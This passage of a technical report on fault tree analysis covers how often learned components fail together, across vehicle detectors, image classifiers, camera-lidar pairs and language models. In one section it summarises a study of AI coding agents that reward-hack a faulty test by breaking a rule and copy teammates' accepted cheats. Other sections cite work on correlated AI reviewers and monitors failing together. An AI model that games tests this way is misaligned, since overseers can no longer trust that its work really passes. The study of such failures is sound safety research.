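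Miralles-Dolz and colleagues report that analysts generally ignore this link between estimates, though it can change the result dramatically. *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* compares dependence between estimates with dependence between failures on a tree with six basic events. Both change the top-event probability significantly, but dependence between failures, where it exists, is likely to have the larger effect. The vehicle fits that pattern, with a joint probability of 0.021 when the estimates are linked and 0.04 when the failures are linked.

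### When one component rarely fails alone

Strong dependence also makes the hull itself less accurate, though it errs on the safe side by overestimating the probability of an accident. The product A·(not V)·T requires the detector to fail while the monitor works. If the two nearly always fail together, this rarely happens, but the hull still counts every case of A·T as an accident.

The limit on the overestimate from the independent case needs one change. In place of q, the marginal probability of the negated event, the analyst uses q\*, the probability of that event given that F0 (the tree when the event has not occurred) is true. The proof is otherwise the same, and gives

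P(H) ≤ P(F) / (1 − q\*)

For the vehicle, F0 is A·T, so q\* is the probability that the monitor is silent given that the detector has missed the obstacle and another vehicle is close behind. This probability is 0.8, so the hull could be up to five times the exact value, compared with at most 43% above it when failures are independent. The actual overestimate is only 9.5%, because most of this vehicle's accidents are collisions with the obstacle, which the hull counts correctly.

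Suppose that the monitor is silent on 99% of the missed obstacles. The true probability of a rear-end collision is then 0.05·0.01·0.1 = 0.00005, but the hull gives 0.005 for that branch, which is a hundred times too high. On a road where only 1% of obstacles are in the vehicle's path, the hull gives a total of 0.00545 instead of 0.000545, about ten times too high. A developer who relied on the hull might add a rear-facing radar to prevent collisions that almost never happen, when the vehicle's real problem is that its monitor is nearly useless.

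The same dependence therefore causes opposite errors in the two branches. Multiplying marginals makes the estimate for A·V·P too low, and deleting "not V" makes the estimate for A·T too high. These errors may partly cancel, so the total can look about right even when both branch estimates are wrong.

Analysts who keep the negated event and use a correlation have to reverse the correlation's sign. As Miralles-Dolz and colleagues explain, if A and V have a correlation of ρ, then A and "not V" have a correlation of −ρ. For the vehicle, the probability that A and "not V" both occur is then 0.05·0.7 − 0.025 = 0.01, which is correct. The wrong sign would give 0.06, more than the probability of A. Reversing the sign is simple for one pair of events but easy to forget in a large tree, where the same correlation may apply to V in one branch and to "not V" in another.

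The hull is tighter if the tree includes the shared cause as an event. When the detector and monitor shared a camera, treating the camera's failure as a separate event removed camera failures from the rear-end branch. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) uses the same idea to calculate event trees, conditioning on every component that two fault trees share so that the remaining probabilities are independent.

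### When an overestimate is not cautious

An upper bound is cautious only if the top event is something bad and the analyst uses its probability directly. Safety arguments often contain other quantities.

Suppose the top event is "the monitor catches a miss by the detector", which is A·(not V), and the analyst wants to show that this happens often enough. With the dependence above, the monitor catches one miss in five, so the true probability is 0.01 per obstacle. The hull of A·(not V) is A, with a probability of 0.05, which implies that the monitor catches every miss. Multiplying marginals gives 0.05·0.7 = 0.035, which implies that it catches 70% of them. Here both steps overestimate the probability, which is dangerous because it makes the monitor look more effective than it is.

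The analyst needs a lower bound here. According to *Monotone Boolean approximation*, a technical report on non-coherent trees, every Boolean function has a best possible monotone upper bound and lower bound. The upper bound is the hull. The lower bound consists of the prime implicants without negated events, because each of those guarantees the top event whatever else fails. A·(not V) has no such prime implicant, so its lower bound is zero. This bound is correct but useless, so the analyst has to measure how often the monitor catches misses.

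For the vehicle's accidents, the lower bound is much better. F has two prime implicants without negation, A·V·P and A·P·T, the second of which came from the consensus law. Together they have a probability of

0.05·0.5·(0.8 + 0.1 − 0.8·0.1) = 0.0205

The two coherent functions therefore place the accident probability between 0.0205 and 0.023, and the true value is 0.021. The lower function, like the hull, is valid however the failures depend on one another, provided the analyst calculates its probability correctly.

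The product is a cautious estimate if the top event is that both components respond correctly to an obstacle. Multiplying gives 0.95·0.7 = 0.665, and the true probability is 0.69, because associated components succeed together more often than independent ones, just as they fail together more often. Positive dependence instead makes combinations of failures and successes, like A·(not V), less likely.

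Subtraction causes a similar reversal. Park and Jung's method gives the probability of a rear-end collision as P(A·T) − P(A·V·T), which with the true dependence is 0.005 − 0.004 = 0.001. An analyst who does not know how A and V are related might use the Fréchet upper limit for the second term as a precaution, but the result would be 0.005 − 0.005 = 0, which implies that these collisions cannot happen. To get an upper bound on the collision probability, the analyst has to subtract a lower limit. That limit is 0.0015 if the dependence is known to be positive, which gives a bound of 0.0035, and zero otherwise, which gives a bound of 0.005.

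Claims of improvement also depend on subtracting one probability from another. Without a monitor, the vehicle would hit every missed obstacle in its path, so the accident probability would be 0.05·0.5 = 0.025 per obstacle. The monitor therefore prevents 0.004 accidents per obstacle. Using 0.01175 as the accident probability with the monitor would put this benefit at 0.01325, more than three times the true figure. The hull with true joint probabilities gives 0.002, which understates the benefit but is safe. Using the hull for an old design and an exact calculation for its replacement would not be safe. If the existing vehicle has a hull probability of 0.023 and a new one has an exact probability of 0.022, the new one looks better even though the existing vehicle's true probability is lower, at 0.021.

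An overestimate of the accident probability can also cause errors when it is used as a divisor. Suppose an analyst wants to know what share of accidents are collisions with the obstacle, perhaps because these injure more people. The correct share is 0.02/0.021, or 95%. Dividing by the hull's probability gives 87%, and dividing by the Fréchet bound of 0.03 gives 67%. Any estimate of injuries per accident based on either of these lower shares would be too low.

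### Negative dependence

Some components fail together less often than chance would suggest. A developer might train the monitor mainly on images that the detector gets wrong. Suppose that the monitor is then silent on only 10% of the missed obstacles, while still missing 30% of obstacles overall. The true accident probability falls to

0.05·(0.1·0.5 + 0.9·0.1) = 0.007

The hull with multiplied marginals still gives 0.01175, which is now 68% too high. Multiplying is conservative when the events in a cut set are negatively dependent. A designer who wants credit for the better monitor has to show that dependence in the data.

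The effect is reversed in the negated branch, where a detector failure with a working monitor is now more likely than multiplication suggests, and so are rear-end collisions. On the road where only 5% of obstacles are in the vehicle's path, the true accident probability is 0.00475. A binary decision diagram of the original tree gives 0.00425, about 11% too low, if it uses marginal probabilities and treats the failures as independent. The hull with the same marginals gives 0.005675, which is still above the true value because A·T covers every possible rear-end collision, whether or not the monitor works.

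Putting the successes back into the calculation can remove that protection. Knudsen and colleagues' success-probability correction remains an upper bound if all the failures are associated, for the same reason as when they are independent. For rear-end collisions, it gives 0.005·0.7 = 0.0035. This is above the true 0.001 when the monitor is silent on 80% of missed obstacles, but below the true 0.0045 when it is silent on 10%.

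The minimal-cut upper bound can fall below the true probability when cut sets are negatively dependent, even if each cut set has only one event. Suppose a machine-learned classifier misreads one speed-limit sign in ten as a higher limit and one in ten as a lower limit, and either error is hazardous. It cannot make both errors on the same sign, so the probability of a hazardous reading is 0.2. The minimal-cut formula gives 1 − 0.9·0.9 = 0.19. Summing the cut-set probabilities gives 0.2, and the sum would still be an upper bound if the errors overlapped.

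Fréchet's lower limit also restricts how well two poor components can compensate for each other's failures. If one fails on 60% of demands and the other on 70%, they must fail together on at least 30%, however different their training. The error rates of the vehicle's detector and monitor are low enough that this limit is zero, so in principle the monitor could catch every miss.

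## Measuring how often learned components fail together

The invented vehicle's monitor stayed silent on 80% of the obstacles that its detector missed. To measure such a figure for real components, engineers run both on the same inputs, compare each output with the correct answer, and count the inputs on which both are wrong. Suppose they do this for 10,000 obstacles:

| | Monitor raises the alarm | Monitor stays silent | Total |
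|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports the obstacle | 6,900 | 2,600 | 9,500 |
| Detector misses the obstacle | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

The monitor raises no alert for 400 of the 500 obstacles the detector misses, or 80%, compared with 30% of all obstacles. Engineers should report both rates and the counts behind them. The 80% alone would not show whether the monitor performs poorly on obstacles in general or tends to miss the same ones as the detector.

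The measured rate of joint failure also depends on whether failures are counted by image or by object. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, describe an image in which two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog. Both detectors fail if the whole image is scored, but if each object is scored separately, at least one detector is right about two of the three and both are right about one. Nagao and Machida calculate such shares for each image and then average over the images, which can also mislead. If both detectors miss the only object in one image and find all nine objects in another, the average joint miss rate is 50%, although they missed one object in ten. The right figure is 10% for a fault tree in which each obstacle is one demand.

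The correct answers need to come from a reliable source other than the components. If engineers label the test images with a third network, any mistake it shares with both components counts as a success. A wrong label can also make two correct components both appear wrong, which counts as a joint failure. If one label in a thousand is wrong, this can raise the measured joint failure rate by as much as 0.001, which is ten times a target of 0.0001.

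### Chance agreement and identical mistakes

Two accurate components agree on most inputs even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a measure called error consistency that corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two components agree on an obstacle when both are right or both are wrong. In the table above, the observed agreement is 0.73. Independent components with these error rates would agree on 0.05·0.3 + 0.95·0.7 = 0.68 of the obstacles, so k is (0.73 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.16.

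An error consistency (k) of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Like a correlation coefficient, k can be small even when the dependence is strong. Error consistency is useful for comparing pairs with different accuracies, but a fault tree requires the joint failure rate itself.

Error consistency also counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ. Goel and colleagues therefore propose CAPA, a measure that counts agreement only when two models favour the same answer and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

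The design determines which kind of joint error matters. The car with two learned readers of speed-limit signs hands control back to the driver when the readers disagree. If both readers are wrong on 2% of signs and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the car adopts a wrong limit on 1.2% of signs and hands over control on the remaining 0.8%, where the wrong answers differ. This distinction doesn't apply when a detector and a monitor both miss an obstacle, because there is only one way to miss it.

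### How difficulty creates dependence

As with the detector and monitor at night, components can err together even if nothing connects them except the inputs. Suppose that half of all inputs are easy, with an error rate of 0.01, and half are hard, with an error rate of 0.19. Two components have these same rates and err independently within each half. Each has an average error rate of 0.1, so multiplying averages gives a joint failure rate of 0.01. The true rate is

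0.5·0.01² + 0.5·0.19² = 0.0181

If one component has failed, the input is probably hard, since 95% of failures happen on hard inputs. The chance that the other component fails too is therefore 0.181 instead of 0.1.

In general, if pA(x) and pB(x) are the two error rates on inputs of type x, then

P(both fail) = mean of pA · mean of pB + Cov(pA, pB)

The covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard for both components, and here it is 0.0081. With three such components, the joint failure rate is 0.0034, more than three times the product of their individual failure rates, 0.001. If the inputs that were hard for one of two components were easy for the other, the two would fail together at a rate of 0.0019, about a fifth of the product of their individual rates, 0.01.

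A trained network always gives the same output for the same image, so an error rate of 0.19 has to be the share of inputs of some type, such as obstacles at dusk, that the network gets wrong. Engineers can check how much of the dependence between two components comes from a known condition by comparing the joint failure rate with the product of the individual failure rates within each type. Any remaining difference means the inputs vary in some other way that affects both components.

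### Independently written programs

The question of how often components fail together is older than machine learning. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a vote among the results, on the assumption that different programmers make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and checked the results against another program they had good reason to trust.

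The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The dependence varied widely between pairs. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of those tests. The Irvine program failed 936 times in all, so if their failures were independent, 0.3 joint failures would be expected. The two least reliable programs failed together 52 times, compared with about 22 expected under independence.

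About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer's precision is limited. More than one student considered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Students could make the same mistakes independently because people tended to get certain parts of the problem wrong.

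Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they say their hypothesis concerned only the statistical independence of failures. In the original paper, they also warn that the result may not extend to other programs. They conclude that multiple versions may be less reliable together than the product of their individual failure probabilities suggests, not that they are useless. The subject is topical again because language models have made extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. If one model writes all the versions, though, they may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

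### Image classifiers

For *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained pairs of small neural networks to classify handwritten letters and photographs of animals and vehicles. They varied the training data, the architecture (how a network's layers are arranged) and the way the initial weights were set, and measured the correlation between the two networks' errors. The last column below shows the results of applying the correlation formula from the previous section to their average figures.

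| Images | Difference between the networks | Error correlation | Average error rate | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | None deliberate | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Letters | Architecture | 0.71 | 8.9% | 6.5% |
| Letters | Training data | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% |
| Photographs | None deliberate | 0.73 | 27.7% | 22% |
| Photographs | Architecture | 0.74 | 27.9% | 23% |
| Photographs | Training data | 0.66 | 33.9% | 26% |

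Changing the architecture had almost no effect. Training on different data made the errors less correlated but also more frequent, so the joint error rate stayed the same for letters and rose for photographs. Judged by correlation alone, the networks trained on different data would have looked like the safer pair.

Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the networks were. Even in the most uncertain group, the errors of letter classifiers that differed in all three respects had a correlation of 0.27. In the most confident groups, the correlation was close to 1, so the rare errors there were nearly always shared. Some of these might be labelling mistakes, but if the errors are real, a vehicle cannot detect shared errors by checking whether its components are confident.

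They then trained the two networks with a penalty for making the same mistakes. A strong penalty brought the correlation for letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A milder penalty left the correlation at about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the networks' combined answer by almost one percentage point.

In another experiment, five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors was only about 0.24. If the errors had been independent, all five networks would have been wrong on about 0.1% of digits, the product of their error rates. They were all wrong on about 3%, roughly thirty times as many.

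### Cameras and lidar

Vehicle developers often combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance using laser light. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that the two sensors' errors should be approximately independent. Fog and heavy rain affect both, but the camera would tend to miss objects while the lidar would tend to report objects that are not there, which the paper treats as separate kinds of error.

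The measurements in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) are evidence that camera and lidar detectors do not miss objects independently. The researchers ran one detector of each type on the same scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If the misses were independent, both detectors would have missed the same object 21.3% of the time, but this happened 31.2% of the time. The lidar detector missed 58% of the objects that the camera detector missed.

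The excess is present at every distance:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Product | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

Distance makes objects harder for both sensors to detect, but it explains only about a quarter of the overall excess in joint misses. If the two detectors erred independently within each distance band, they would both miss about 24% of all objects, well below the observed 31.2%. An object's size and the number of laser points that hit it also matter. Cao and colleagues find that these factors interact, so an object that is both distant and hit by few points is harder to detect than the separate effects would suggest.

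These rates are far too high to use directly for a vehicle, because they count misses in single frames for every labelled object around the car, including many that no vehicle would need to brake for. The data also have no labels for how light or weather affected each object, so they cannot be used to test the argument about fog. But the dependence is strongest in relative terms within 10 metres, where joint misses are 1.8 times as frequent as the product of the separate miss rates.

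### Language models

Public leaderboards record the answers many language models give to the same questions, which makes their errors easy to compare. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two such leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

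More accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models and found the same trend. Models of similar accuracy from different developers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Replacing two mediocre components with two better ones will therefore usually reduce the number of errors but may increase the share of errors that both components make.

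Shared mistakes also affect error measurements. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers.

Majority voting works poorly when most of the models make the same error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

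*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' errors in forecasting 568 events. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, but on different questions. A surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some of the gap could be due to the choice of events.

Measuring how often pairs of models fail together is not enough to predict how often a whole group will. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models and found that all 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%. Giving each pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. If an accident requires three or more components to fail, engineers should count how often all of them fail together.

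### Dependence created by interaction

Components can also fail together because one influences another. For example, a monitor that receives the detector's list of obstacles as input may learn to rely on it. Testing each component separately on the same images would not reveal this dependence.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how a teammate's cheating influences AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents had to write programs, but they could pass one faulty test only by breaking a rule. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted.

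Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Nobody had labelled any work in these networks as accepted. Similar agents facing the same faulty test might cheat together even without influencing each other, so the comparison between neighbours does not isolate influence perfectly. But the influence is real, because in other experiments Vaid changed only the label on an identical cheat, and this strongly affected how many agents copied it.

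Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated too. In the networks, warnings from honest agents worked better, and after three more rounds 12% of agents cheated instead of 30%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so this kind of dependence also varies by model.

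The relevant figure for a fault tree is how often one agent fails after another has failed in the actual system. If each agent cheats on about 7% of tasks when working alone, an engineer who multiplied that rate by itself would expect two agents to cheat together on 0.5% of tasks. But if the second agent sees the first one's accepted cheat and then cheats 94% of the time, both cheat on 6.6% of tasks.

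### What reduces dependence

Separate development alone does not guarantee different mistakes. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) calls it a common error to confuse the two, and recommends making different design choices deliberately. The measured effects of such choices vary a good deal:

| Difference between components | Measured effect |
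|---|---|
| Architecture of image classifiers | None on error correlation for letters (0.71) |
| Training data of image classifiers | Correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters and from 0.73 to 0.66 for photographs |
| Company behind language models | Same wrong answer 2 to 7 percentage points less often |
| Base architecture of language models | Same wrong answer 8 points less often |
| Family of language models | Correlation falls from 0.53 to 0.46 on mixed questions and from 0.40 to 0.38 on harder ones |
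| Different language models instead of repeated answers from one | Correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.42 |

The effects for company and base architecture come from Kim and colleagues, and the last two rows from Chen. Buying a second language model from another supplier evidently helps much more than asking the same model twice, but less than one might hope. When Chen combined three models of similar accuracy, their lower correlation raised accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points over three answers from the best model.

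Giving the components different information seems more promising. The networks that saw digits from different angles had a correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that saw the same image of a letter. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ and the networks with different views were less accurate. The camera and lidar detectors have a correlation of about 0.40, but Cao and colleagues report no comparable figure for two cameras, so their data do not show how much the second type of sensor helps.

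According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), the correlation between failures determines how much a diverse design helps, and there is little practical advice on training learned components to be diverse. But correlation should not be the only criterion. Suppose the invented vehicle's detector misses 5% of obstacles, and the vehicle could have either a monitor that misses 30% of obstacles, independently of the detector, or one that misses 5% of all obstacles but 20% of those the detector misses. The joint failure rates are 0.015 and 0.01, so the second monitor is better at preventing collisions, even though only its failures are correlated with the detector's.

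### How many demands a test needs

If a test finds no joint failures in n independent demands, engineers can be 95% confident that the joint failure rate is below about 3/n. A more precise estimate requires observing joint failures. After k of them, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√k, or 10% for 100 failures.

| Joint failure rate | Demands without a joint failure needed to show that the rate is no higher | Demands needed to expect 100 joint failures |
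|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 75 | 2,500 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 100 million |

Learned components often fail frequently enough for engineers to measure joint failures directly. To estimate the vehicle's 80% figure to within five percentage points, engineers need about 250 obstacles that the detector missed. At a miss rate of 5%, that takes about 5,000 obstacles. The margin of error is wide, however, when there are few joint failures. Chen's 17 failures in 330 problems are compatible with a true rate from 3.0% to 8.1%.

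Testing more of the difficult cases can make the estimate of the joint failure rate more precise. The detector and monitor each miss 2% of obstacles by day and 30% at night. On a route with 10% night driving, a random sample of 10,000 obstacles would contain about 94 joint failures, while a sample with 5,000 obstacles from each condition would contain about 452. Weighting the night result by 0.1 and the day result by 0.9 then gives the correct overall rate of 0.0094, with about half the standard error of the random sample.

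Repeated images of the same obstacle add less information than images of different obstacles. If each obstacle appears in 40 images and each component gives the same result in all 40, 10,000 images contain 250 independent results. The 187,544 objects in the study by Cao and colleagues come from 6,019 frames, about 31 per frame, and neighbouring frames often show the same objects. Engineers should therefore resample whole drives rather than single images when they calculate a margin of error.

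For very safe systems, it is tempting to test each component separately and multiply. Suppose the target for joint failure is one in a million. If the components are independent, each needs a failure rate of at most one in a thousand, and about 7,400 tests without an error would be enough for both. But as Gottschalk and colleagues show, when the components have the same small failure rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint failure rate is approximately

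ρ·p + p²

With a correlation ρ of 0.01, the joint failure rate is eleven in a million, eleven times the target. To rule out such a correlation, engineers would have to show that ρ is no larger than about 0.001. This takes almost four million joint tests, about as many as testing the joint failure rate directly.

By one estimate, showing directly that a vehicle's perception is sufficiently safer than human driving would take 1.5 trillion camera frames, even under the most favourable assumptions. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million frames, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at very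 low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace one.

### When conditions change

A measured joint failure rate applies only to the mixture of inputs in the test. In the example with easy and hard inputs, changing the mixture changes both the rate and how far it exceeds the product:

| Share of hard inputs | Average error rate | Product | Joint failure rate | Joint rate ÷ product |
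|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.028 | 0.0008 | 0.0037 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.100 | 0.0100 | 0.0181 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 0.172 | 0.0296 | 0.0325 | 1.1 |

Multiplying the components' error rates is most misleading when hard inputs are rare, even though the components look accurate then. On a difficult route, an engineer might measure a joint failure rate 1.1 times the product of the error rates. Applying that ratio to an easy route would underestimate the joint failure rate there by more than three quarters. It is safer to measure the joint failure rate separately for each condition and weight each rate by how often that condition occurs on the new route.

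Weighting cannot correct for conditions that the test left out. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that frozen frames or delayed data can corrupt the input before a vehicle combines its sensors. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) calculates how a shared fault can affect three AI reviewers that approve actions by majority vote. The group wrongly approves 0.4% of unsafe tasks without the fault and 99.6% when all three reviewers receive a faulty observation. The calculation treats the reviewers as independent once the fault is present, so the shared faulty input alone is enough to cause almost complete failure. It does not show how often such faults occur in practice.

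Seemingly minor changes can also matter. Chen asked the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. With options, there was practically no question that every model got wrong. Without them, every model failed on 10 (12.7%). The difference is probably partly because at least one of many models will often guess correctly from a short list. In Vaid's study, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had no earlier work to look at and their instructions left out that sentence. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), giving models reference documents did not prevent joint errors. Averaged over several groups of three, all three models gave the same wrong answer to 5.9% of medical questions without the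 documents and 6.5% with them.

Improving one component can also invalidate the estimate. Suppose the vehicle's developer collects the obstacles that the detector missed and the monitor caught, and retrains the detector until it finds all of them and makes no new errors. The detector's miss rate falls from 5% to 4%, but the share of its misses that the monitor also fails to catch rises from 80% to 100%. An engineer who combined the new miss rate with the old 80% would calculate a joint failure rate of 3.2%, when the actual rate is still 4%, as it was before the retraining.

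## Entering dependence in the tree

Fault tree programs multiply the probabilities of basic events unless the analyst specifies how the events depend on each other. There are several ways to do this, which need different information, and a simple system is enough to compare most of them. In this system, two learned detectors monitor the same road, each misses 1% of obstacles, and the top event is that both miss the same obstacle. Multiplying gives 0.0001, but the right answer could be anything from 0 to 0.01, depending on what the analyst knows about the two detectors.

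### A shared cause as a basic event

If the analyst knows what makes both detectors fail, the cause can go into the tree. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe the usual way of doing this. The analyst adds the cause as a basic event C and replaces each failure that it can produce with an OR gate, whose inputs are C and the component's own failure. If D1 and D2 are the detectors' own errors, then

both miss = (C + D1)·(C + D2) = C + D1·D2

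Suppose that thick fog blinds both detectors on 0.2% of demands. Fog then accounts for 0.002 of each detector's miss rate of 0.01, and each has a miss rate of about 0.008 on the remaining demands. The probability that both miss is 0.002 + 0.998·0.008² = 0.00206, about twenty times the product of their overall miss rates.

The cause can also be a gap in the training data. If neither detector was trained on overturned lorries, and one obstacle in 5,000 is an overturned lorry that both miss, this gap alone adds 0.0002 to the probability of a joint miss. For language models that review each other's work, *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* lists causes outside the models, such as a corrupted search index or a tool that all of them use. No program can find such causes from the tree alone. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that experts have to go through the cut sets and ask what could trigger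 several of the failures at once.

Repeated images of one object need the same treatment. If one airport sign in a hundred is so worn that Pai's detector never recognises it, the braking system fails on at least 1% of signs, fifty times the target. A basic event for "unrecognisable sign" would make this failure rate obvious in the tree.

In a tree with negated events, the shared cause has to appear wherever the component does, including in the branches where the component works. Take the invented vehicle with the dependence used earlier, where A has probability 0.05, V has 0.3 and both occur together on 0.04 of demands. One explanation that fits these figures is a condition C, with probability 0.0362, that blinds both components. The detector's own error D then has probability 0.0143 and the monitor's own error M has 0.2737. Substituting A = C + D and V = C + M gives

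F = C·P + D·M·P + D·(not C)·(not M)·T

The last product contains "not C" because a blinded monitor cannot raise an alarm. An analyst who adds C to the first branch but writes only "not M" in the second will get (C + D)·(not M)·T for rear-end collisions. This expression includes impossible demands, on which the monitor is blinded but still raises the alarm, and they increase the calculated probability of a rear-end collision from 0.001 to 0.0036.

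If the explicit event is entered correctly, it also tightens the hull, as it did for the shared camera. The hull becomes C·P + D·M·P + D·T, which has a probability of 0.0212. Without C, the hull's probability is 0.023, and the true value is 0.021.

This method suits causes that disable both components almost every time, but fog often only makes errors more likely. If there is fog on 1% of demands and each detector misses half the obstacles in fog, entering "fog" as event C would give a joint miss rate of at least 0.01. The correct figure is about 0.0025 if the detectors err independently in fog.

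### A fixed share of failures

Sometimes the analyst suspects shared causes but cannot list them. The most common method in industry is then the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a component's failures assumed to affect all similar components at once. For two components with failure probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

With β = 0.1, the two detectors fail from a common cause with probability 0.001 and each fails independently with probability 0.009, so both miss with probability 0.00108. Nearly all of this comes from the assumed common failures, so the result is about as reliable as the analyst's reason for choosing β.

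For hardware, the reason for the chosen β usually comes from a checklist. *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, in *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, gives up to 85 points in its first column for putting channels on separate circuit boards, 90 for separate racks and 95 for separate rooms or buildings. It also gives up to 100 points for pairing an electronic channel with a mechanical or pneumatic one. Higher scores justify a lower β. These criteria make sense for failures caused by heat, damp or a severed cable, but two copies of a network that receive the same image will miss the same pedestrian even if they run in different buildings. The international standard IEC 61508-6 (IEC, 2010) describes the method as one for "hardware-related" common-cause failures.

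A new checklist for learned components would have to be based on data about them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers or model families can overstate how diverse a system is, so awarding points for different suppliers or network designs could be misleading. The paper recommends measuring how the models behave and checking the result against actual failures. Gottschalk and colleagues trained letter classifiers with no deliberate differences between them. Reproducing the classifiers' joint error rate would take a β of about 0.73. With a β of 0.1, an analyst would predict joint errors on 1.5% of letters, but the measured figure was 6.5%.

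Even a measured β may not apply to another route. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) questioned whether a single correlation coefficient could describe programs whose chance of failing together varies with the input. The same objection applies to β. In the earlier example, the components had error rates of 0.01 on easy inputs and 0.19 on hard ones. For these same components, the β that reproduces the joint failure rate is 0.11 when 10% of inputs are hard and 0.026 when 90% are.

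When two components have different failure probabilities, the model does not determine which one to use in calculating the common part. Ten per cent of the vehicle detector's failure probability is 0.005, while ten per cent of its monitor's is 0.03. The model also cannot represent components that fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For negated events, the analyst must also subtract the common failures from the success branch. With β = 0.1, the probability that the first detector misses an obstacle and the second finds it is 0.01 − 0.00108 = 0.00892. Software that adds common failures only to a finished list of cut sets may still use 0.01·0.99 = 0.0099. An analyst can catch this error by checking that the probabilities of "A and V" and "A and not V" add up to the probability of A, as they must under any method.

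### Splitting by operating condition

An analyst who has error rates for each operating condition can calculate the whole tree separately for each one and weight the results by how often the conditions occur:

P(F) = Σ w(c)·P(F given c)

Here w(c) is the share of demands in condition c. The analyst assumes independence only within each condition. Suppose the vehicle's detector and monitor each miss 2% of obstacles by day and 30% at night, a tenth of demands are at night, and P and T have their usual probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1:

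| | Day | Night | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 0.00216 | 0.0660 | 0.00854 |
| Hull | 0.00218 | 0.0705 | 0.00901 |
| Original tree with average error rates | | | 0.00572 |
| Hull with average error rates | | | 0.00584 |

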